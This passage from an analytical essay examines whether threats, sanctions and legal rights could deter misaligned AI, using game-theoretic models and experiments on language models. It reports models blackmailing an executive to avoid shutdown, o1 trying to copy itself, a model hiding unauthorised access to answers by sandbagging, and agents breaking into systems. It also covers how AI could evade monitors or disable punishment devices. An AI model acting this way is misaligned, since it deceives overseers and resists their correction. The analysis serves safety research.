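The result holds only if highly capable systems are rare enough that people let low scorers continue, and if people treat an AI caught hiding its capability no worse than an honest one. If the AI in the example lost a further 10 when caught, hiding would be worth −2 on average and it would do better to be honest. People would need a penalty that the AI minded more than being halted, such as deleting its weights after halting it. Mohseni recommends instead that the decision to halt not depend on capability alone. For example, a company could choose to halt a capable system only if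 it also behaved badly, though the AI would then have a reason to hide its bad behaviour.

### When misaligned variants spread

Developers constantly copy, modify and retire AI systems, so "the AI" is a population of variants. Mohseni assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave some resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep everything. Misaligned variants therefore spread unless the expected sanction on them (the chance of detection multiplied by the share of resources lost) is at least as large as the share that aligned variants give up.

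Suppose aligned variants leave 20 percent of their resources to humans, and monitors detect half of the misaligned variants. If each detected variant loses 30 percent of its resources, misaligned variants lose 15 percent on average. That is less than aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants spread. If each detected variant loses 60 percent, the average loss is 30 percent and misaligned variants die out.

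False alarms, which Mohseni's model leaves out, raise the sanction required. If the monitors in the second case also wrongly punished a quarter of the aligned variants, those variants would lose about as much from these mistakes as they were supposed to gain from the threat, and the misaligned variants would still spread.

If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, fewer of them do their job as misaligned variants spread. In the case with a 30 percent sanction, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population.

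The assumption about spreading doesn't fit today's AI very well. Companies decide which models to copy, and customers decide which to use, so a model that grabs resources may be withdrawn. Mohseni counts such decisions as sanctions. They can work even on an AI that has no information about them, because they remove misaligned variants rather than deterring them, and in this respect they are closer to containment than to punishment.

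### Nothing left to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that threatening AI with legal penalties would fail for a different reason. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to switch off or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own. A misaligned AI therefore expects people to stop it whether or not it breaks a rule. Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with invented payoffs, in which a human "attack" includes shutting down or retraining the AI.

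| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | Each gets 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | Each gets 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. A fine or criminal penalty would not deter an AI that already expects to be destroyed. Such an AI also has a reason to strike first and as hard as possible, because a limited attack would leave people able to hit back. Killing one chief executive, for instance, would bring a much larger group of humans into the conflict.

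A retaliation device that would work even after the AI had won could change the AI's choice, so the claim that further threats add nothing is too strong. Suppose the device has a 60 percent chance of destroying everything a victorious AI has gained. Attacking would then be worth 2,000 to the AI on average if humans left it alone, and 400 if they attacked. Staying peaceful would be worth 3,000 and 0 in the same two cases, so the AI would now choose peace if it expected peace, but would still attack if it expected an attack. It would have little reason to expect peace, because humans would still get more by attacking a peaceful AI than by leaving it alone. Humans would therefore have to bind themselves to spare an AI that complied as well as to punish one that didn't.

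Whether a binding threat could restrain a stronger AI depends heavily on whether the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and say they chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game that can have two stable outcomes, one where both sides attack and one where neither does. Which one happens then depends on what each side expects the other to do, and an AI that thinks an attack is imminent has more reason to seize control. A government that announced a retaliation device might therefore make war more likely if the AI took it as preparation for a first strike.

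Total destruction is also a bad penalty for minor offences. Suppose an AI has copied a file without permission, and attacking its operators would have a 5 percent chance of success. If a successful attack is worth 20 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0, attacking is worth 1 on average. If people are certain to destroy the AI for copying the file, not attacking is worth 0, so it will attack. If they only suspend its service for a day, leaving it with 1.5, it will accept the suspension.

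### Legal rights and trade

The simplest way to reassure an AI would be a law against shutting it down without good reason. Salib and Goldstein think this would not be enough. Such a right benefits the AI only by making humans worse off, so the AI would expect humans to abolish it once it became a burden. There might also be no terms that suit both sides. In their example, an obedient AI must get a payoff of more than 1,000, or it would rather fight, and humans must get more than 3,000, or they would do better to let the AI go its own way. Both conditions can be met when there is 5,000 to share but not when there is 3,999.

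One proposal would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. People might give an AI computing time in exchange for a new cancer treatment. Each trade would leave both sides better off and would be small enough for courts to enforce. Over many trades, the expected gains would exceed what either side could seize by attacking. Property would also give the AI something to lose besides its existence, so a court could fine it for a small offence and keep heavier penalties for worse ones.

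*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and argues that an AI should have inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. It predicts that even a superintelligent AI would value these rights, because they would protect it from other AI systems as well as from humans. The proposal would make compliance safer for the AI, but it gives up some of the deterrence that Salib and Goldstein hope to gain, because a court could not threaten to take this property away.

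Mohseni replies to Salib and Goldstein that trade restrains an AI only while trade is worth more to it than breaking the rules. Suppose human work adds 5 units to the output of an AI that could produce 100, and people need 20 percent of the resources. The AI gains 5 units by trading with them and 20 by taking everything. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful even if AI were better at every task, because an AI whose time was very valuable might pay them to do less valuable work. Mohseni accepts that people might still add something, but they would have to add more than the AI could gain by taking the resources they need. A law could protect them only if someone could enforce it against the AI. If the enforcer were another AI, people would depend on that system's goodwill instead.

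The two positions are closer than they seem because Salib and Goldstein set aside the case that most concerns Mohseni, in which AI is so powerful that it needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them. Legal rights could keep the peace for a time, perhaps a long time, without solving the problem of AI that later becomes this powerful.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about that later period. His model begins with an AI that wants zinc and can buy it or steal it. The AI buys the zinc if people would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it, which is the same condition as in the two-step threat game. If nobody can punish the AI, people might still move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less from them. If there is no rival, a patient AI may take only part of what people produce so that they keep producing.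 And if the AI has no long-term interest in them, people can refuse to make more than they need to survive until it pays in advance.

All of these protections require the AI to want something that people make, so they do not cover Mohseni's case of an AI that has no use for people. Thompson also sets a lower standard, asking whether people would escape catastrophe. They could do that and still end up much poorer than they were before AI.

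### Copies, and AI that does not mind being shut down

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that deterrence would work at all against a powerful AI outside human control. They note that a deterrent needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour. They think an AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy would be unlikely to respond this way. They give little argument for this, and an AI capable of escaping would probably understand a threat very well. The better reason for doubt is that the punishment might do it little harm.

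An AI could reduce this loss by copying itself. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI are working towards the same goal, and people destroy 900 of them. If the survivors can replace the lost copies within a week, the AI loses less than 2 percent of a year's output. If humans needed 20 percent of resources, γ would have to exceed 20 percent, and this loss is far below that. Destroying the computers would cause a larger loss, because they take longer to replace than software.

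Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. A threat to their shared goal could then restrain all of them. If each copy cares mainly about its own future, people would have to identify the copy that offended. Punishing every copy for one copy's offence would be easier, but it would give each of them less reason to behave. If there were 1,000 copies and each had a 0.1 percent chance of offending on a given day, an obedient copy would still face about a 63 percent chance of being punished that day for another's offence.

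A shutdown can matter to an AI even if it doesn't fear death. Goldstein follows the common argument that almost any goal is easier to pursue with more power and resources, and an AI that has been switched off cannot pursue its goal at all. In Mohseni's model, too, the AI cares about its output and not its own survival. But the threat does little to deter the AI if it expects to finish its work before anyone acts, or if another system will finish it.

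The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July may have cared only about the evaluation in front of them. If so, a threat to delete them the following week would have given them no reason to stop. A rule cancelling the score of any run that broke into another company's computers might have done more, as long as the agents expected someone to notice.

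## How today's AI models react to threats

Most arguments about threatening an AI assume that it weighs what it would gain by defiance against what it would lose. Researchers have begun to test this on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents. In their experiments, stated penalties sometimes work as intended, sometimes have no effect, and sometimes backfire. Language models learn first by predicting human writing and then from scores on tasks, so a model's reaction has at least three possible explanations.

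| Explanation | What should change the model's behaviour | What this implies for a punishment device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model weighs the penalty | The size and likelihood of the punishment | It can deter a model that believes in it, but the model may also try to avoid detection |
| The model imitates writing about threatened people and machines | The wording of the threat and the story around it | A harsher threat may produce defiance, and a more reliable device adds little |
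| The model follows habits from training | Whatever earned high scores in training | A new threat does little until training has taught the model to respond to it |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Researchers can separate them by changing only the penalty or only the story.

### Penalties written into a prompt

The simplest experiment adds a sentence to the model's instructions. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such additions on five older models, including GPT-4o. Some promised a $1,000 reward, threatened punishment or appealed to guilt. The models then rated their own motivation higher, but their work did not reliably improve. Telling them a task was meaningless made their work worse.

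Another part of the study is more relevant to deterrence, which depends on what a target chooses rather than how well it performs. When given a choice between two tasks, the models picked one more often if it came with a reward or a threat of punishment. But they had no evidence that anyone would reward or punish them, so they may have been imitating how people respond to rewards and threats.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models a clear reason to decline mathematics, medical and science questions when unsure. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 1 and 100 points. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would average −9.1 points per question at the highest penalty if it answered everything, so it should answer only when it is more than 99 percent sure. The models typically declined fewer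 than 1 percent of questions and made about as many errors at the highest penalty as at the lowest.

Penalties had a much larger effect when the researchers applied them during training. They trained a small model on logic puzzles and took away a point for each wrong answer. The model learned to decline about 60 percent of the hard puzzles and 10 percent of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from 15 percent to below 2 percent. When the penalty was 20 points, the model learned to decline every puzzle.

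Penalties changed behaviour when they were part of training but hardly did so when given as an instruction, which is good evidence for the explanation based on habits. So a government that announced a punishment for models already in use might see little change. A developer could train models to take announced penalties into account, but this may be difficult. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty its prompt stated, it adjusted in the right direction but only weakly.

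### When a fine becomes a price

A stated penalty can also make a model less obedient. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant and choose a toner cartridge supplier. The researchers told the assistant to keep costs down, but also that environmental law required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. In some trials, the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400.

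| Model | Chose a certified supplier, rule only (percent) | With the small fine added (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 |
| Five others, including Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 |

The fine was no larger than the saving, and the company probably wouldn't have to pay it, so an assistant that cared only about cost would break the rule. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. The parents apparently treated the fine as a price for extra care.

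The penalty seems to have affected the choices of the seven models that complied less often, but it doesn't explain all of their behaviour. In another version, the instructions said that certification was optional, an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. A certified supplier was then cheaper on average if the chance of a fine was above one in three. Gemini 3 Flash still chose one only 18 percent of the time, apparently because the word "optional" influenced it more than the expected cost did.

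The company would have paid the fine, so the experiment shows how models reason about penalties rather than whether they mind being punished. It still suggests a problem with Schelling's advice to make small, believable threats. If a model already obeys a rule, adding a small, uncertain penalty may teach it what breaking the rule costs. Punishing one system as a lesson to others could also backfire, since compliance broke down in some trials when the researchers mentioned another company's assistant, whether auditors had fined it or failed to catch it.

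### Sanctions in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied punishments that agents actually received. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town where AI agents talk, work and vote, and can also steal, attack one another and set fire to buildings. All the agents ran on a Grok model because the Grok town had been the most violent in the original project. Across four studies and 79 runs, they compared blocking crimes in advance with punishing them afterwards.

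In one study, punishment did not change the behaviour of the agents that received it. A single agent, whose instructions had pushed it towards crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them. Blocking, a form of containment, worked in every run that used the strictest rules, and it stopped 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs.

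More certain punishment may have restrained the other agents. Where a tamper-proof record of every action was available, it confirmed 92 percent of the victims' reports, while witnesses alone confirmed 42 percent. Towns with the record had fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs, but this is weak evidence because a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 19 percent of the time.

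The last study tested a faked trigger. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the system that judged complaints. When that organisation cheated, the system upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. The innocent agents kept filing reports without success, and none proposed removing an agent that belonged to the cheating organisation. If the agents had been weighing penalties carefully, they would probably have reacted to a system that punished them whatever they did.

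Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping technology that did well in these tests, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. The main result also depends heavily on one agent that was following its instructions. It shows that a sanction can fail to stop an agent from committing a crime its prompt calls for, but it is weaker evidence about agents that commit crimes without being prompted to.

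### Models that expect to be replaced

The best-known experiment on threatened models is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. Researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers removed less harmful options. In a summary reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said that models from every major developer it tested showed at least some willingness to act this way. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use.

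In a different test, OpenAI's o1 model found messages suggesting that it would soon be replaced. It tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement about 2 percent of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites research that found some leading models resist being shut down when a task is unfinished.

The blackmail experiment didn't test deterrence, though it is often taken as evidence of how AI responds to threats. The executive was going to shut the model down however well it behaved, so the model had nothing to gain by complying. Salib and Goldstein warn about this situation. To test deterrence, researchers would have to tell the model that it would keep running as long as it behaved.

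It is also unclear why the models chose blackmail. They may have calculated that it was the only way to achieve their goals. Or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a machine learns from the same inbox about its own shutdown and an affair. Either way, the people running a punishment device should cut off a capable system's access before telling it that it will certainly be shut down.

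### Pleasing the grader

Models do respond strongly to one incentive, the score they expect to receive. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores each of a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to pursue high scores from the grader instead of what their developers want.

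Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

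| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing (percent) | If it believed the grader rewarded honesty (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version kept its promises when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though, according to the documents, OpenAI's leaders preferred it to finish the task. This suggests that training had given it a habit of working out what the grader wants and doing that.

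A punishment that lowered a model's score might therefore deter it more than a threat of deletion. That fits the earlier suggestion that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in might have responded to a rule cancelling their scores. But such a threat works only while the model thinks a grader will notice the offence. Højmark and colleagues mention a newer example from Anthropic's report on its Mythos model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The risk of being caught led the model to hide the offence rather than avoid it.

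### Threats between simulated governments

Researchers have also put models in charge of countries in simulations, where they make threats as well as receive them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier studies of this kind. In one, five models chose daily from 27 actions during a two-week crisis, and all were prone to sudden escalation. In another, models were most aggressive when playing the United States. This suggests imitation, since a model may draw on what people have written about the country it plays.

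In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played nuclear crises against one another. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that the simulations ran for more than 300 turns and that all three models readily crossed nuclear thresholds. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent backed down on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent. Judging that rate requires knowing how often opponents back down when nobody threatens them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, so the rate mostly reflects how others reacted to that one model.

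The models judged a threat's credibility by what the other side had already done. At one point GPT-5.2 promised "appropriate measures" if its opponent used nuclear weapons, but it was still only signalling after Claude had begun limited nuclear use, which made the threat look empty. Claude made far fewer threats, and its actions matched them more closely. Yet opponents backed down after 29 percent of Claude's threats and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's, so being more believable brought Claude little immediate benefit.

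If an AI judged real threats in the same way, it would give more weight to whether people had punished earlier systems than to written laws or policies. But the models were playing national leaders with large arsenals, so their choices are weak evidence of what a model would do if threatened with shutdown. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* investigates whether the cultural associations of a particular language can make models more restrained. If a model responded differently to the same threat when only the language changed, that would suggest it was imitating rather than weighing the consequences.

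### Model welfare and the wish to survive

Some people also ask whether punishing an AI could wrong it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced on 8 October and in force since 12 November, bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) lists ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing among the exceptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) links the rule to Anthropic's research into whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration.

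Anthropic's ban would probably not prevent anyone from punishing a model for misbehaviour, since deterrence counts as a purpose and the policy applies to the company's customers, not to governments. But if models have interests, a false alarm could wrong the model as well as harm the people who rely on it.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, doesn't think models have such interests. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness probably requires a living body. He is more worried about control. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as an open question, and he thinks a system trained this way will act as if it is entitled to freedoms and protections. In a later interview, he said that promising in training to protect a model's welfare would make the model "extremely difficult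 to control" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, 2026).

His argument raises a difficulty for any punishment device, even if he is wrong about consciousness. In the threat game, an AI that values being shut down at 0 complies if punishment is more than 60 percent likely. If it valued shutdown at −5, it would comply at anything above 30 percent, but it would also gain more by disabling the device or hiding its offences. Training a model to value its own survival could therefore make it both easier to deter and more dangerous when deterrence fails.

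Anthropic's approach might reduce that danger by making an ordinary retirement less bad for the model. The company promised to keep retired models' weights. It also interviewed Claude Opus 3 about its preferences and gave the model a blog when it asked to keep publishing its thoughts. Suleyman objects that such answers prove little, because a model trained to discuss its inner life will do so. For the same reason, a model's statement that it fears deletion is poor evidence of how much the threat of deletion would restrain it. What the model gives up to avoid deletion would be better evidence.

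Højmark and colleagues' method could help test Suleyman's claim about control. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that its welfare matters and another on documents saying that it does not. They could then compare how often each copy breaks a rule when the penalty is shutdown, and how often each tries to escape the penalty.

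## Punishments that can be called back and punishments that cannot

People who build a punishment device have to decide whether anyone can call the punishment off. A punishment is irrevocable if nobody can stop or undo it, and revisable if somebody can. An irrevocable punishment is a more believable threat to an AI, but people can't correct it after a false alarm or hold it back in an emergency nobody foresaw. Economists call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility.

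### The price of an override

A rule-maker can also keep the power to break a rule at some loss to itself. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed that a government appoint a strict central banker, as Rogoff had suggested, but be able to overrule the banker at such a loss. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, summarise her result that this arrangement works better than a fully independent banker if the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the size of the loss.

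In Barro and Gordon's model, suppose the gain from each point of surprise inflation, b, is normally 4 but rises to 8 in a crisis. The banker minds inflation four times as much as the public does, and the government takes a penalty of 8 if it overrules him. If he sets inflation at π, the government gains (b − π)²/2 by overruling him, before the penalty.

- In a normal year the banker chooses 1 percent. Overruling him would gain the government 4.5, which is less than it costs, so it leaves him alone.
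- In a crisis he would like 2 percent, but the government would gain 18 by overruling him. He therefore raises inflation to 4 percent, where the gain is only 8 and the government no longer has a reason to step in.

The government gets some flexibility without ever giving anything up for it. An agency with the power to shut down AI systems might behave the same way, restoring service to hospitals before politicians could overrule it.

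How much people lose by calling off a punishment also determines how strong the threat is. In the threat game, the humans gain 3 by letting an offence pass. In practice, the gain would depend on how badly people needed the AI that day. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and people lose c by calling off the punishment. They call it off whenever the gain exceeds c, so the AI faces punishment with probability c/10. The AI complies only if that probability is above 60 percent, so c must be more than 6. If c is 7, people could call off the 30 percent of punishments that would hurt them most, and the AI would still comply.

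In *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003), the penalty for breaking a commitment is mainly the reaction of an audience rather than a loss of money. Voters can remove a government, but they notice only simple events, such as the dismissal of a central banker. Specialists can tell a justified exception from an excuse, but they are too few to decide an election. Germany's central bank announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. The bank explained the misses to the experts who followed its policy, and its reputation did not suffer.

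Specialists would matter even more for AI, because people should not be penalized for stopping a false alarm. If the penalty were always 7, they would let a mistaken shutdown continue when stopping it would save them only 5. Outside engineers with access to the system's records could confirm that an alarm was false and excuse the officials who cancelled the shutdown.

Mihov and Sibert doubt that a government could choose the price and the banker's preferences so precisely. They also point out that nobody can define an emergency exactly. British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", a phrase an opportunistic government could stretch. Officials who wanted to spare a popular AI service could stretch any emergency exception in the same way.

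### How much discretion to leave

A law can limit how lenient officials may be instead of charging for an override. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study a person who will be tempted to overspend but may also have a good reason to spend that nobody else can verify. Suppose he has $100 to spend over this year and next. When he thinks calmly, he judges that he should spend $50 this year if his needs are ordinary and $60 if they are as great as they could be. Temptation would raise these amounts to $67 and $75.

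No possible need justifies spending more than $60, so he loses nothing by ruling it out in advance. The best limit is somewhat lower, because moving it slightly below $60 barely hurts him when his need is greatest and restrains him in all the cases where he is merely tempted. Amador and colleagues find that, under fairly broad conditions, the best rule is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be.

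The equivalent for AI would be a minimum penalty. A law might require officials to suspend an offending system for at least a week, but let them choose a longer suspension. The minimum should be longer if officials would be under heavy pressure to keep the system running. A minimum would help little if the worst plausible emergency would justify no suspension at all and such emergencies are fairly common.

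Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best rule can include deliberate waste. A fee that officials forfeit when they show leniency is such waste, so there may be a case for combining a minimum penalty with a costly override.

A different solution is possible if outsiders can verify an emergency at some expense. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe how world trade rules let governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but require them to prove that their circumstances justify exceeding it. Similarly, a law could let officials shorten a 30-day suspension to ten days on their own, but require a court to confirm the emergency before they shorten it further.

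### A test for an automatic device

An automatic punishment is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. It prevents harm by making an attack less likely, and it causes harm whenever it fires, whether or not an attack has taken place. It therefore passes the test if:

fall in the chance of attack × loss from an attack > cost of firing × chance that it fires

Suppose a device cuts the yearly chance of an attack by an AI from 5 percent to 3 percent. An attack does 100 units of harm, and firing the device does 40. The device prevents an expected 2 units of harm from attacks each year, so it prevents more harm than it does only if its yearly chance of firing is below 5 percent. If it always responds to a real attack, those responses account for 3 percentage points, so the yearly chance of a false alarm must be below 2 percent.

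An override could let people stop nine in ten false alarms. But the AI may hope to talk them into using it after a real attack, so suppose the chance of an attack falls only to 3.5 percent. The benefit then drops to 1.5, and the chance of firing must stay below 3.75 percent. Real attacks account for 3.5 percentage points of that, which leaves 0.25 points for false alarms that nobody stops. Since people stop nine in ten, the false alarm rate can be as high as 2.5 percent.

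The higher limit makes the override look more useful than it is, as the average yearly benefit of each device shows.

| Yearly chance of a false alarm | Irrevocable device | Device with the override |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 percent | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 1 percent | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 percent | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2.5 percent | −0.20 | 0 |
| 5 percent | −1.20 | −0.10 |

The irrevocable device is better if the false alarm rate is below about 1.9 percent. Above that rate the override is better, but by almost nothing. The override is mainly useful as protection against a mistake in the design. If the builders expect a false alarm rate of 1 percent and it turns out to be 5 percent, the override reduces their yearly loss from 1.2 to 0.1. This is a strong argument for including an override, because nobody can measure such a small risk in advance and someone may fake the trigger.

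But the override must not weaken deterrence much. If the chance of an attack fell only to 3.6 percent, the device would fail the test even with no false alarms. A very harmful punishment is also hard to justify. If firing did as much damage as an attack, the device would have to cut the chance of an attack by more than half, even if it never fired by mistake.

Undoing a mistaken punishment can work better than preventing it. Suppose nobody can stop the device from firing, but people can reverse the punishment once they prove that the alarm was false, which reduces the harm of a mistake from 40 to 10. If a guilty AI is no more likely to escape punishment than before, the chance of an attack stays at 3 percent, and the device can tolerate a false alarm rate of up to 8 percent.

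The right response also depends on the quality of the evidence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a country that cannot be sure who has attacked its computers, or whether anyone has. If the country commits in advance to the best retaliation policy, every potential attacker attacks less often. But that policy may involve retaliating less after ambiguous signals. For example, suppose five real attacks and five false alarms each produce a weak signal every year. If the commitment cuts the attacks to two, only 29 percent of the weak signals are genuine. An automatic device should therefore respond to clear evidence and leave doubtful cases to people.

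### Overrides in the earlier cases

The table compares the main cases by what sets off the penalty or other response, who can stop it, whether those it is meant to influence know about it, and what happened.

| Case | Trigger | Who can stop it? | Visible? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn's doomsday machine | Five nuclear explosions over the United States | Nobody | Yes, by design | Nobody built it |
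| Perimeter | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact, once leaders have switched it on | Most likely the officers in the bunker | Not to Americans until 1993 | Never launched a counterattack |
| British letters of last resort | A commander concludes that the government is gone | The prime minister beforehand, the crew afterwards | Yes, except for the instruction | No commander has had to act on one |
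| China's circuit breaker | A 5 or 7 percent move in share prices | The regulator | Yes | Suspended after four trading days |
| Independent central bank | The bank's own judgment about inflation | Politicians, by changing the law | Yes | The Federal Reserve raised rates in 2026 despite pressure for cuts |
| US budget cuts of 2013 | No agreement on savings by the deadline | Congress and the president together | Yes | Took effect, then shrank in four deals |
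| UN snapback | A complaint and 30 days without a resolution to continue relief | The complaining state, or a Council vote without a veto | Yes | Sanctions returned, but Russia and China reject them |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic, by rewriting its policy | Yes | Rewritten before it caused a pause |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An official's order after a serious incident | The official or a court | Yes | Still in committee in late November 2026 |
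| Expiring chip licences | Nobody renews the licence | The regulator, by signing | Yes, if announced | A design for AI chips |

The only fully irrevocable device was never built. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) suggest a reason in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*. Policymakers hold back from strong commitments because they may need to break them, and breaking a stronger commitment does them more harm.

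The budget cuts and the UN sanctions took effect because the people who wanted to stop them needed their opponents' agreement. Anthropic rewrote its promise without needing such agreement. It also describes its current roadmap of safety goals as "subject to change", although it says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them.

### Racing to commit first

So far only the humans have been able to bind themselves. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers what happens when both sides can. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out his steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, before thinking carefully about what it is committing to. If both commit without knowing that the other has, they crash.

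The following payoffs come from an example in Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The humans hold firm by carrying out the threat, and the AI holds firm by defying it.

| | AI holds firm | AI gives way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans hold firm | Each gets −9 | Humans get 5, AI gets 1 |
| Humans give way | Humans get 1, AI gets 5 | Each gets 3 |

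Suppose one side thinks there is a chance x that the other has already bound itself to hold firm, and otherwise expects it to give way. Binding itself is then worth 5 − 14x on average and giving way is worth 3 − 2x, so binding itself is better if x is below one in six. If both sides put the chance below one in six, both bind themselves and each gets −9.

Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could fall into this trap more easily than people, because they could make a lasting commitment by changing their own code. He imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it slightly differently. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held. Reputation and experience usually stop people from making such commitments, and a capable AI might see the danger too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes benefits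 of AI commitments, such as a binding promise to erase private information, but warns that the ability to make them could also enable extortion and prevent people from correcting a mistake.

An AI might need only seconds to commit itself irrevocably to ignoring threats, while a legislature takes months to pass a law. Once people learned of the AI's commitment, a new threat to punish it would be pointless. An irrevocable device they had already built would punish the AI without having deterred it. An override would let them cancel the punishment, but an AI that knew about the override would have more reason to commit itself first.

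*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that when companies agree to slow down AI development, a company gains more by breaking the agreement the longer a rival takes to respond. A human institution that needs months to react would give an AI the same advantage.

Even an AI that can commit faster than people has to convince them that it cannot back down, and they cannot simply read a commitment in a model's weights. A published law is easier for an AI to verify. Humans can also act before an AI is able to bind itself, and developers can prevent it from changing its own code. Containment helps because it does not depend on who committed first.

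Another approach is to make a clash less harmful while both sides bargain as if the harm were unchanged. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes ways to do this. Simply softening the punishment would lead both sides to take more risks, because if each side lost 2 instead of 9 in a clash, holding firm would be better whenever x was below 40 percent.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution, both sides agree to replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5, using side payments and an option that neither would normally choose. A clash then gives each side −2. If only one side gives way, it gets 3 and the other gets 5, and if both give way, each gets 4. Holding firm is still better only when x is below one in six, so both sides should act as before, and neither does worse in any outcome. But humans and the AI would first need a way to make binding agreements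 with each other.

### Designs in between

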